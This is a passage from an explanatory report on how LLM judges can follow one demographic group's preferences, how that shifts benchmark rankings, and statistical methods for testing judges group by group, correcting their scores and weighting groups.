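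Polling every user and taking the majority label for each prompt would have produced the same error as the judge. A would still have won 70% to 30%, because majority voting ignores group 2 on the 55 disputed prompts. A would also win, by 60% to 40%, if each user voted once for whichever chatbot they preferred more often. The user-weighted rate is the right one for predicting how often users will prefer each chatbot's answers, but voting theory offers other rules, such as maximal lotteries, which can pick a winner at random with calculated probabilities.

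### When a leaning cancels out

The judge's win rate for A is 22 percentage points too high. For any judge that follows group 1, the error is

error = (1 − s)(w₁ − w₂)

where s is group 1's share of users, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of prompts on which each group prefers A. Here that is 0.4 × (70 − 15) = 22.

The error depends only on the difference between the two rates, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Suppose group 2 prefers B on 28 of the 70 prompts where group 1 prefers A, but prefers A on 27 of the 30 prompts where group 1 prefers B. The groups still disagree on 55 prompts, so the judge still agrees 100% with the majority label, 78% with the average user and 45% with group 2. But group 2 now prefers A on 70 − 28 + 27 = 69 prompts, which makes the user-weighted rate 69.6% and the judge's error only 0.4 points. The agreement rates are the same in both examples, so you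 can't tell from them whether a ranking is right.

Disagreements add up across prompts when the systems differ on the trait that the groups disagree about. If A apologizes at length and B is brief, a judge that favors apologies will consistently favor A. If both systems write in the same style, that leaning has little effect on which one wins. The ranking also stays the same if a judge scores every system's emails half a point lower than older readers would.

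Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't reduce the error. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around the judge's 70% runs from about 61% to 79%. With 10,000, it runs from about 69% to 71%, which makes the evaluators more certain of the wrong winner. Changing the kinds of prompts can change the error, because a benchmark with more math questions has fewer prompts on which the groups disagree. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that model rankings on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, varied substantially between categories of prompts and were unstable on politically contested ones.

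An error that doesn't cancel changes the winner only if it is larger than the real difference between the systems, so a leaning of a few points mainly matters when the systems are nearly tied. In the first example, A would still have won if group 2 had preferred it on more than 20 prompts. Members of real groups also disagree with each other, which usually brings the groups' win rates closer together. If group 1 preferred A 55% of the time and group 2 preferred it 45% of the time, the user-weighted rate would be 51%. A judge that reported group 1's 55% would be four points too high but would still name the right winner.

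### Judges compared with human votes

Real judges show both outcomes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges repeat 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), where people choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The comparisons covered nine chatbots. Han and Kim ranked them by the human votes and by each judge's verdicts, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

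τ = 1 − 2d / N

Here N is the number of pairs of chatbots (36), and d is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and exactly opposite ones have a τ of −1.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | τ with the human ranking | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
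| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because the judges could declare a tie, while Han and Kim left out comparisons that human voters had called ties. Haiku often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the chatbots almost as they did, so most of its disagreements canceled out. Luna's disagreements did not cancel out in the same way, because it favored Anthropic's chatbots by 0.245 more than voters did, on a scale where a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked the company's older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

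More verdicts didn't fix these leanings. Han and Kim tested 23 pairs of chatbots for which the human win rate was at least ten points away from 50%. They drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair and checked whether a judge named the voters' winner in at least 95% of the samples. Haiku and Flash-Lite met this standard with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs. Opus didn't meet it at any sample size on 8 pairs, and Luna didn't on 16.

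Han and Kim's study shows that a judge's own standard can change how models rank on a leaderboard. It doesn't show which groups the judges follow, because nobody knows the voters' age, race or education. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

### How much rankings differ between groups

A judge's lean toward one group can change a ranking only if the groups would rank the systems differently. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested whether they do in the HUMAINE project. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK, in groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages. Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on four qualities and overall.

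Petrova and colleagues measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If 28 models were ranked at random, the average difference would be 9.3 places. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, also ranked first among older people in both countries.

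These shifts are probably partly noise. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons across 28 models, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190. A model's win rate estimated from one group's data alone would have a standard error of around four percentage points. Petrova and colleagues' statistical model reduces this noise by pulling each group's results toward the overall result. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and when models are nearly tied, a tiny change in scores can move one several places.

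The study doesn't report how far ranks would move between random groups of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.3 places for ethnicity reflects real differences. The result for age is more convincing because the shift was about twice as large as the other two, and the groups were of similar size, so noise should have affected all three characteristics about equally. Readers of most benchmarks can't make even this rough check, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

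All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and supplied those in this study. The company therefore benefits from the conclusion that AI developers need feedback from demographically varied samples. But the researchers released their data, so others can check the analysis.

HUMAINE measures differences between people's preferences, not a judge's error. Petrova and colleagues used language models to flag careless participants and describe the conversations, but only human choices went into the rankings. A judge that exactly matched the preferences of Americans aged 18–34 would rank Magistral first, but no judge in the study did this. A judge's preferences can also differ more from every group's than the groups' preferences differ from each other.

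The order of the characteristics also differs from that in the studies of text ratings, where the gap was most consistent for race. The two kinds of study measure different things. If Black raters find most comments somewhat more offensive than White raters do, a judge can match them less well on every comment. But when people choose between two models, a general difference in strictness affects both models equally and cancels out. A group whose ratings a judge matches poorly may therefore still rank models much as other groups do.

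Participants rated the models as tied on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% for the overall choice. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. A judge that had to name a winner each time would often choose where most people had no preference, so its own standard would determine much of the score.

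### Letting one group choose the model

Rankings matter most when someone uses them to choose a model for other people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated this choice with the PRISM data, which Elle later used to test reward models. At the end of 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message and the participant rated the answers.

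Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from their US sample, let each group choose the model with the highest average rating, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Choices made by 100 men gave the whole US sample worse results than choices made by 100 representative people. When 100 White people chose, the average over everyone was slightly better than with a representative group, but the results for non-White people were worse.

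Anyone who picks the top model on a leaderboard whose judge follows one group is applying that group's preferences to everyone. US participants rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when it was one of the four answers. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred one of the other three answers more often than not.

The ranking also depended on where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the US, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. These figures come from 1,246 people in total, so the regional groups are much smaller. Kirk and colleagues found that with random samples of 100 people, almost any of the ten best models could rank first, so some of the regional shifts may be noise. The topic of conversation also affected the ranking. Zephyr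 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report larger shifts between languages. They analyzed about 89,000 votes on 52 models from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In rankings for individual language families, the top five models overall were an average of 5 to 14 places from their overall positions. Grok 4 came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

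This is weak evidence that speakers of different languages have different standards, because a model may rank low in Arabic simply because it writes poor Arabic. Some groups also had as few as 50 votes, about two per model. Moondra and colleagues tested each language's ranking on the votes they had used to calculate it, which makes any ranking look more accurate than it is. Their most striking result is that a set of five rankings "covers" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicts it confidently. Two rankings in exactly opposite order, with large enough gaps between the models, would cover every vote, even if people had voted at random.

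### No judge-scored leaderboard re-ranked by group

Demographic groups sometimes rank models differently from one another, and LLM judges sometimes rank models differently from people. No study has yet re-ranked an LLM-judged leaderboard using ratings from real demographic groups, so it isn't known how often a judge's lean toward a particular group changes the winner.

Two studies have come close using simulated people. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) had 1,000 artificial personas, grouped by age, technical skill and other characteristics, rate user interfaces generated by 14 models. The overall rankings were similar across groups, but some models moved by up to six places when ranked on how much control their interfaces gave the user. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests chatbots as emotional companions, found that its ranking barely changed between groups of simulated users. But the same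 judge scored the conversations for every group, so this is weak evidence about whether real users from those groups would have scored them differently. Personas are also a poor substitute for human raters in both studies, because demographic prompts often fail to reproduce real groups' ratings.

Re-ranking by group is practical, at least with human votes. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 9,702 judgments of which debaters were more persuasive and calculated separate rankings by the raters' age, gender and politics. The raters agreed poorly on individual excerpts (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188), yet all nine AI systems ranked above all 13 human debaters overall. This is another example of how raters can disagree on single items and still produce a clear ranking when the differences between systems are large.

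### Checkable answers and open-ended preference

Whether a leaning makes a score invalid depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If there is a correct answer, such as the result of a calculation, the judge only has to check whether the response gives it, so there is little room for a demographic leaning. Many such benchmarks use exact matching instead of a judge. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. A leaning can still affect the score if the judge also grades the explanation, since AI graders have taken marks off for informal language even in math.

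A benchmark of open-ended preferences, such as which of two replies is more helpful, has no correct answers apart from what people prefer, so its score is meaningful only for a stated population. If a judge follows the preferences of young Americans, the score could be a valid measure of what they prefer, but not of what users in general prefer. Whoever runs the benchmark has to decide whose preferences to measure before anyone can estimate the judge's error or correct the score with human ratings.

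### Expert rubrics

A rubric written by experts narrows what the judge has to decide. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations, gives GPT-4.1 a list of criteria written by physicians and asks whether a response meets each one. To validate the judge, physicians graded responses against 34 of the criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check and got 0.707. It then used the same judge to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, although the physicians had validated the judge on chatbot responses.

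Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed the physicians' 60,896 grades. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, but the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in grades. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. This suggests that no group of physicians is consistently much stricter than the rest, which would limit one kind of leaning.

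Individual physicians still differ noticeably. The variance between them is 0.0043, so the share of criteria they mark as met has a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. The average share is about 76%, so a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark about 69% as met. Groups could also disagree about particular kinds of cases without differing in overall strictness. If doctors in one country were more willing to recommend home treatment for fever, for example, the difference would mostly fall within the 81.8%. The data can't show whether such differences exist, because the physicians are anonymous and 94.1% of cases had only two physicians.

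Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when it had no such problem. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with disagreement on 13.4% of cases. Clearer test conversations might therefore make scores depend less on the judge's own standard. But whoever writes the rubric still has to choose whose standard to use. HealthBench measures what physicians think a good response contains, and patients might give more weight to reassurance or plain language.

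### Safety and fairness

Safety and fairness benchmarks are the most vulnerable to a judge's leaning. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions they reviewed were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Developers may also use these benchmarks to decide whether a system is acceptable, not just whether it is better than another. A leaning can change that decision even when it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose a judge rates 4% of chatbot A's responses and 6% of chatbot B's as unsafe, while a stricter group of users would rate 10% and 15% as unsafe. Both rank A as safer, but if the developer's limit is 5%, A passes by the judge's ratings and fails by the users'.

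OpenAI's early work on fairness shows how much a benchmark score depends on validating the judge. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024) tested whether ChatGPT answered users differently depending on their names. In the gender comparisons, GPT-4o acted as the judge. It read two responses to the same message, one written for a user with a typically female name and one for a user with a typically male name, and decided whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. It found that this happened in less than 0.1% of random English chats.

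The researchers validated the judge by comparing its ratings with those of people recruited through Prolific. For gender, the raters were balanced between men and women, and judged 50 pairs of responses. For each racial comparison, half of the raters came from each of the two groups. The table compares GPT-4o's ratings with the raters' average. "Same direction" is how often the direction of the stereotype matched in both.

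| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The judge was a good substitute for the average rater on gender, and it matched male and female raters about equally well. The match was weaker on race and poor for the Hispanic–White comparison. Noisy human ratings can't easily explain that poor match, because Llama 3.1 405B correlated at 0.69 with the same ratings. However, the samples were small.

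Balancing the raters gives each group equal weight in the average, but a judge's ratings can match the average without matching those of either group. Eloundou and colleagues compared the judge with male and female raters separately for gender, but for race they reported only how well it matched the combined average.

In the study's main comparison, GPT-4o generally found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. ChatGPT may have produced fewer of them, or GPT-4o may have missed some that people would have recognized. Eloundou and colleagues say readers should take the weaker match on race into account when interpreting this result.

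## Testing a judge group by group and correcting its scores

A judge can match the average rater well but still match some groups poorly, so researchers need to test it against each group. If it matches a group poorly, they can use a small set of human ratings from each group to correct its scores. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

### The alternative annotator test

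An agreement rate or a correlation doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to use, because neither has an accepted threshold. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result, which needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks who is closer to the remaining raters, that person or the judge. Let a be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and b the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that person if

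a > b − ε

by a statistically significant amount. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the human raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some version of the prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. There, with a basic prompt, none of the models beat any of the three expert raters.

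The test favors judges that follow the majority. For categorical ratings, Calderon and colleagues proved that the best possible judge always gives the majority vote. If a group is outvoted on every item, a judge can therefore get a perfect result without ever giving that group's answer. One remedy they suggest is to give raters from minority groups more weight. Suppose a judge beats two White raters but not a Black rater. It has beaten 2/3 of the raters and passes, because it needs at least half. If the Black rater counts twice as much as each of the others, the share falls to 2/4 and the judge still passes. With triple weight, the share is 2/5 and the judge fails.

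### Replacing one human rating in three

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to rate many of the same items. In many datasets, each person rates only a few. *AltRA-Test*, a November 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, removes this requirement by ignoring who gave each rating. The procedure is:

1. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
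2. For each item, draw three of its human ratings at random.
3. Make a copy of each set of three and replace one of the human ratings in it with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human sets (R_h) and for the mixed sets (R_m).
5. Repeat all of this several hundred times, a method known as the bootstrap.

The judge may lower agreement slightly, by a margin of

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

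Here c is the largest acceptable increase in disagreement, k is the number of ratings per item, and k_c is the number of ratings per item for which the researchers chose c. With three ratings per item and the recommended c of 0.1, the margin ε is 0.1 × (1 − R_h). If human agreement (R_h) is 0.20, the margin is 0.08, so agreement may fall to 0.12. The judge passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

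The advice to use about 100 items comes largely from simulations in which the correct labels were known. Judges that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Judges that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time.

The paper also recommends using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. The margin grows as people disagree more, so even a useless judge can pass when agreement is very low. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above that.

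The test also worked on a set of real images with known labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 95 of 201 cases when each used its best prompt.

### Thirteen groups in DICES-350

Researchers test a judge against one group by drawing all three human ratings from that group. *AltRA-Test* did this for 13 groups in DICES-350, defined by age, education, gender or race. Four models passed when the ratings came from the whole pool: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma, a small open-weight model, passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed only with the Latinx raters, while Luna failed with those raters and two other groups.

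The results are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that group testing exposed a misalignment with one group. A judge fails whenever the data don't show that it is good enough, so a failure doesn't show that it is bad. All of these failures were narrow, and the judges had the smallest margin with the Latinx raters because those raters agreed with each other more than any other group did. The table shows the margins calculated from the formula.

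| Raters | Number | Human agreement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 123 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.082 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.086 |

The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty because it resamples conversations and ratings but not raters. All three models failed when compared with the same 22 Latinx raters, so the failures aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

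Some of the passes are weak evidence too. In eight of the 13 groups, including White raters, human agreement was below the recommended 0.2.

A good judge may fail one of the 13 tests by bad luck. If it had a 98% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all 13 only 77% of the time. With an 88% chance per test, it would pass all 13 only 19% of the time. The real figures would be somewhat higher because the groups overlap (every rater belongs to one group for age, one for education and so on).

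A judge that isn't quite good enough for any group can also pass some tests by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each one, and the results are again independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. This matters if someone reports only the groups where the judge passed, but not if it has to pass in every group. Calderon and colleagues recommend a statistical correction for testing a judge in several domains, and the same correction would work for groups. If only one of 13 results looked significant, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0012 instead of 0.05.

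A judge can pass a test on pooled ratings but fail for a small group, because small groups have little influence on the pooled result. Latinx raters make up 18% of the DICES-350 pool. After the judge's rating replaces one of the three human ratings, the remaining two both come from Latinx raters only 3% of the time. The simulations in *AltRA-Test* show the same effect. When a large group and a small group had different standards, judges that followed the large group usually passed, while those that followed the small group rarely did, even if they made fewer errors than the human raters.

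Testing a judge on each group separately requires many more human ratings than a pooled test. With three ratings per item from each group, testing five racial groups on 100 items takes at least 5 × 3 × 100 = 1,500 ratings, compared with 300 for a pooled test. POPQUORN has only about one Black rater per comment, so it can't support a test for Black raters.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

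These tests treat a rating as the rater's whole opinion, but a form can force people to choose between two answers they find equally reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), an expanded version of their toxicity study, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues show how this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

Suppose people rate 100 comments as "toxic" or "not toxic". They find only "toxic" reasonable for 30 comments and only "not toxic" reasonable for another 30. For the other 40 they find both labels reasonable, but they choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Judge A labels all 40 borderline comments "not toxic" but gets 10 of the 60 clear ones wrong. Judge B gets all the clear ones right but labels the borderline ones "toxic". In the usual validation, A agrees with people on 90 comments and B on only 60.

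If a developer wants to remove every comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic, the 40 borderline comments should go, so B makes the right decision on all 100 comments and A on only 50. If the developer wants to remove only comments that nobody could reasonably call "not toxic", A is better again. Which judge is better depends on the developer's policy, which can't be inferred from the forced ratings.

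The proposed remedy is to have raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. Researchers then calculate the share of raters who included each rating and compare the judge with those shares. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the most extreme case, judges chosen using forced ratings performed 31% worse than judges chosen with the new method.

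The drawback is that raters have to consider every option and researchers usually have to collect new ratings, because most datasets contain only forced choices. For yes-or-no questions, an easier solution is to add a "maybe" option for people who find both answers reasonable.

Forced choices could also make groups seem to disagree when they don't. If men and women find the same comments borderline, but men tend to choose "not toxic" and women "toxic", their ratings will differ even though they agree about what is reasonable. The statistical model in Guerdan and colleagues' first version doesn't account for this, because they assume that everyone who finds both ratings reasonable chooses between them in the same way. Asking people in each group for every rating they find reasonable would show whether the groups actually disagree.

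### Correcting the score with a small human sample

A judge that fails a test can still be useful if researchers measure its error and subtract it. The judge rates everything, people from each group rate a small random sample, and the average difference between the two corrects the judge's overall score. For a given group, the corrected score is

θ = (1/N) Σ J_i + (1/n) Σ (H_i − J_i)

Here J_i is the judge's rating of item i and H_i is a group member's rating. The first sum covers all N items, and the second covers only the n sampled items. Guerdan and colleagues note that evaluators increasingly use this method, known as prediction-powered inference, to combine human and LLM ratings.

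Suppose a judge reads 10,000 replies from a chatbot and finds 80% of them acceptable. People from two groups then rate the same random sample of 200 replies. Group 1 disagrees with the judge on 10% of the sample and group 2 on 24%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to the judge, in the sample | 81% | 81% |
| Acceptable according to the group, in the sample | 79% | 65% |
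| Correction, in percentage points | −2 | −16 |
| Corrected score for all replies | 78% | 64% |
| Standard error of the corrected score | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Standard error using the group's ratings alone | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The correction removes the judge's average error for both groups, but it saves less money for group 2 because the judge matches that group less well and its ratings add much less information. Using the judge is worth about 120 extra human ratings for group 1 and only about nine for group 2. Researchers would need about 430 ratings from group 2 to estimate its score as precisely as group 1's.

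The human ratings have to be of the same chatbot's replies, because a judge that favors long apologies will have a different error for a chatbot that apologizes a lot. With ten chatbots, five groups and 200 ratings for each combination, researchers would need 10,000 human ratings, which should come from many different people. Telling the judge to answer as a member of the group is not a substitute, because it often fails to reproduce the group's ratings.

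The method also corrects only the average. It can't identify which of the 10,000 replies group 2 would reject, so it doesn't help when the judge is used to filter individual replies. It treats the human ratings as correct, so forced choices can distort the corrected score too.

### Choosing the weights

Once each group has its own score, a benchmark can combine them:

overall score = Σ w_g θ_g

where θ_g is the score for group g and w_g is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot above is A, and a second chatbot, B, has corrected scores of 74% for group 1 and 72% for group 2.

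| Weights (group 1 / group 2) | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| 50% / 50% | 71.0% | 73.0% |

A wins if group 1's weight is more than two thirds, and B wins if it is less. More data would make the four group scores more precise but couldn't determine the weights. To predict how often current users will be satisfied, it is sensible to weight each group by its share of users. But a group may be a small share of users because the product serves it badly, and its dissatisfaction would then count for little. Equal weights avoid this, but they give each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one. For a safety benchmark, a developer could also give more weight to people who are more likely to be harmed.

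Giving a small group more weight makes the score less certain if the group has few ratings. If group 2 had given 20 ratings instead of 200, A's overall score would have a standard error of about 2.8 points with 80/20 weights and 5.3 points with equal weights. An evaluator who wants equal weights therefore needs to recruit more people from small groups.

A benchmark with no explicit group weights still weights groups implicitly. Averaging all the human ratings weights each group by how many ratings it happened to supply, and an uncorrected judge applies whatever standard it has.

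### Panels of several judges

Another common suggestion is to replace one judge with a panel of different models and average their scores or take a majority vote. This reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. If one model scores a reply too low and another scores it too high, the average may be about right. But the error in the average score is the average of the members' errors, so if they all err in the same direction, the panel does too.

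In the stories for five African communities, for example, each of the five judges gave the Xichangana stories an average score at least 36 points too high, so any average of the five would also be at least 36 points too high. Majority voting can make the problem worse. If four judges follow one group's standard and the fifth follows another's, the fifth is outvoted whenever the groups disagree.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested panels of different models and prompts on news summaries. A panel of all their models beat an average of only 2% of the human experts, while GPT-4o mini alone, with four rated examples in its prompt, beat 77%. A shared tendency to score lower than the experts probably explains much of the panel's poor result. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency, while most of the models gave it to only about 30%.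 The examples helped the models match the experts' use of the scale.

Panels do sometimes help. In *AltRA-Test*, a basic prompt produced 75 passes out of 201, while taking the majority of one model's answers to three different prompts produced 83. This took three sets of model calls instead of one, and it averaged out differences between prompts, not between models. Evaluators who want a panel to represent several groups should first check that, for each group, its members err in different directions. This check requires the same human ratings as correcting a single judge.

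### Choosing several models instead of one

A benchmark doesn't have to name a single winner. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, studied a voting method that gives each model a probability. It starts with the margin between each pair of models:

M_ij = (w_ij − w_ji) / n_ij

where w_ij is how often voters preferred model i to model j, and n_ij is the number of comparisons between them. A margin of 0.6 means that i won 80% of the comparisons. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities such that a model drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. One always exists, even if voters prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Adding a copy of a model doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

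The result can depend heavily on how many votes each group casts. In an example from the paper, English and Spanish speakers compare three models.

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% prefer 1 | 80% prefer 1 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% prefer 2 | 80% prefer 2 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% prefer 1 | 80% prefer 3 |

If English speakers have 51% of the weight, model 1 beats both others overall and gets a probability of 100%. If their weight falls to 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 and the preferences form a cycle. Model 1's probability then drops to about 49.5%, the same as model 3's, and model 2 gets 1%.

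Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximize the lowest win rate over a range of possible group weights. If the range includes every possible mix, the robust lottery in this example uses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in each group, whichever model it faces. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. English speakers are worse off under the lottery, because among them model 1 alone would at least tie with every model, while the lottery wins only 40% of comparisons with model 1.

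With LMArena's votes divided by language, the ordinary maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, while the robust lottery sometimes chose DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4 instead. The method was also applied to the HUMAINE votes, divided by ethnic group. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate for the groups with the lowest rates and slightly lowered it for the groups with the highest.

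The method needs enough votes from every group. It doesn't produce a ranking, so a company that can deploy only one model would have to draw it at random or choose it by some other rule. Protecting the worst-off group is also a value choice, because a very small group can determine the result, and a group that the evaluator didn't define gets no protection. The method also doesn't correct the votes, so if they come from a biased LLM judge, the lottery will reflect that bias.

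### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can't check whose standard a score reflects unless the report includes some basic information:

- the exact version of the judge and its full prompt, including any rubric and example ratings
- how many people from each group supplied ratings, how the researchers recruited them, and how many ratings each item received
- whether raters had to choose one answer or could mark every reasonable one
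- how well the members of each group agreed with each other, which *AltRA-Test* recommends reporting next to the test result
- the judge's average error for each group, with its direction and a confidence interval
- every test the researchers ran, including the groups and prompts for which the judge failed, and the margin they allowed
- the group weights, the reason for choosing them, and whether other reasonable weights would change the winner

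Once the researchers have collected the ratings, publishing most of this takes little extra work. For chatbot A, the report could state that the judge accepted 80% of replies, and that the corrected scores were 78% for group 1 (95% confidence interval 74% to 82%) and 64% for group 2 (58% to 70%). It could also state that A beats chatbot B only if group 1 gets more than two thirds of the weight. If the researchers have no ratings from a group, the report should name that group and state that nobody has tested the judge against it.
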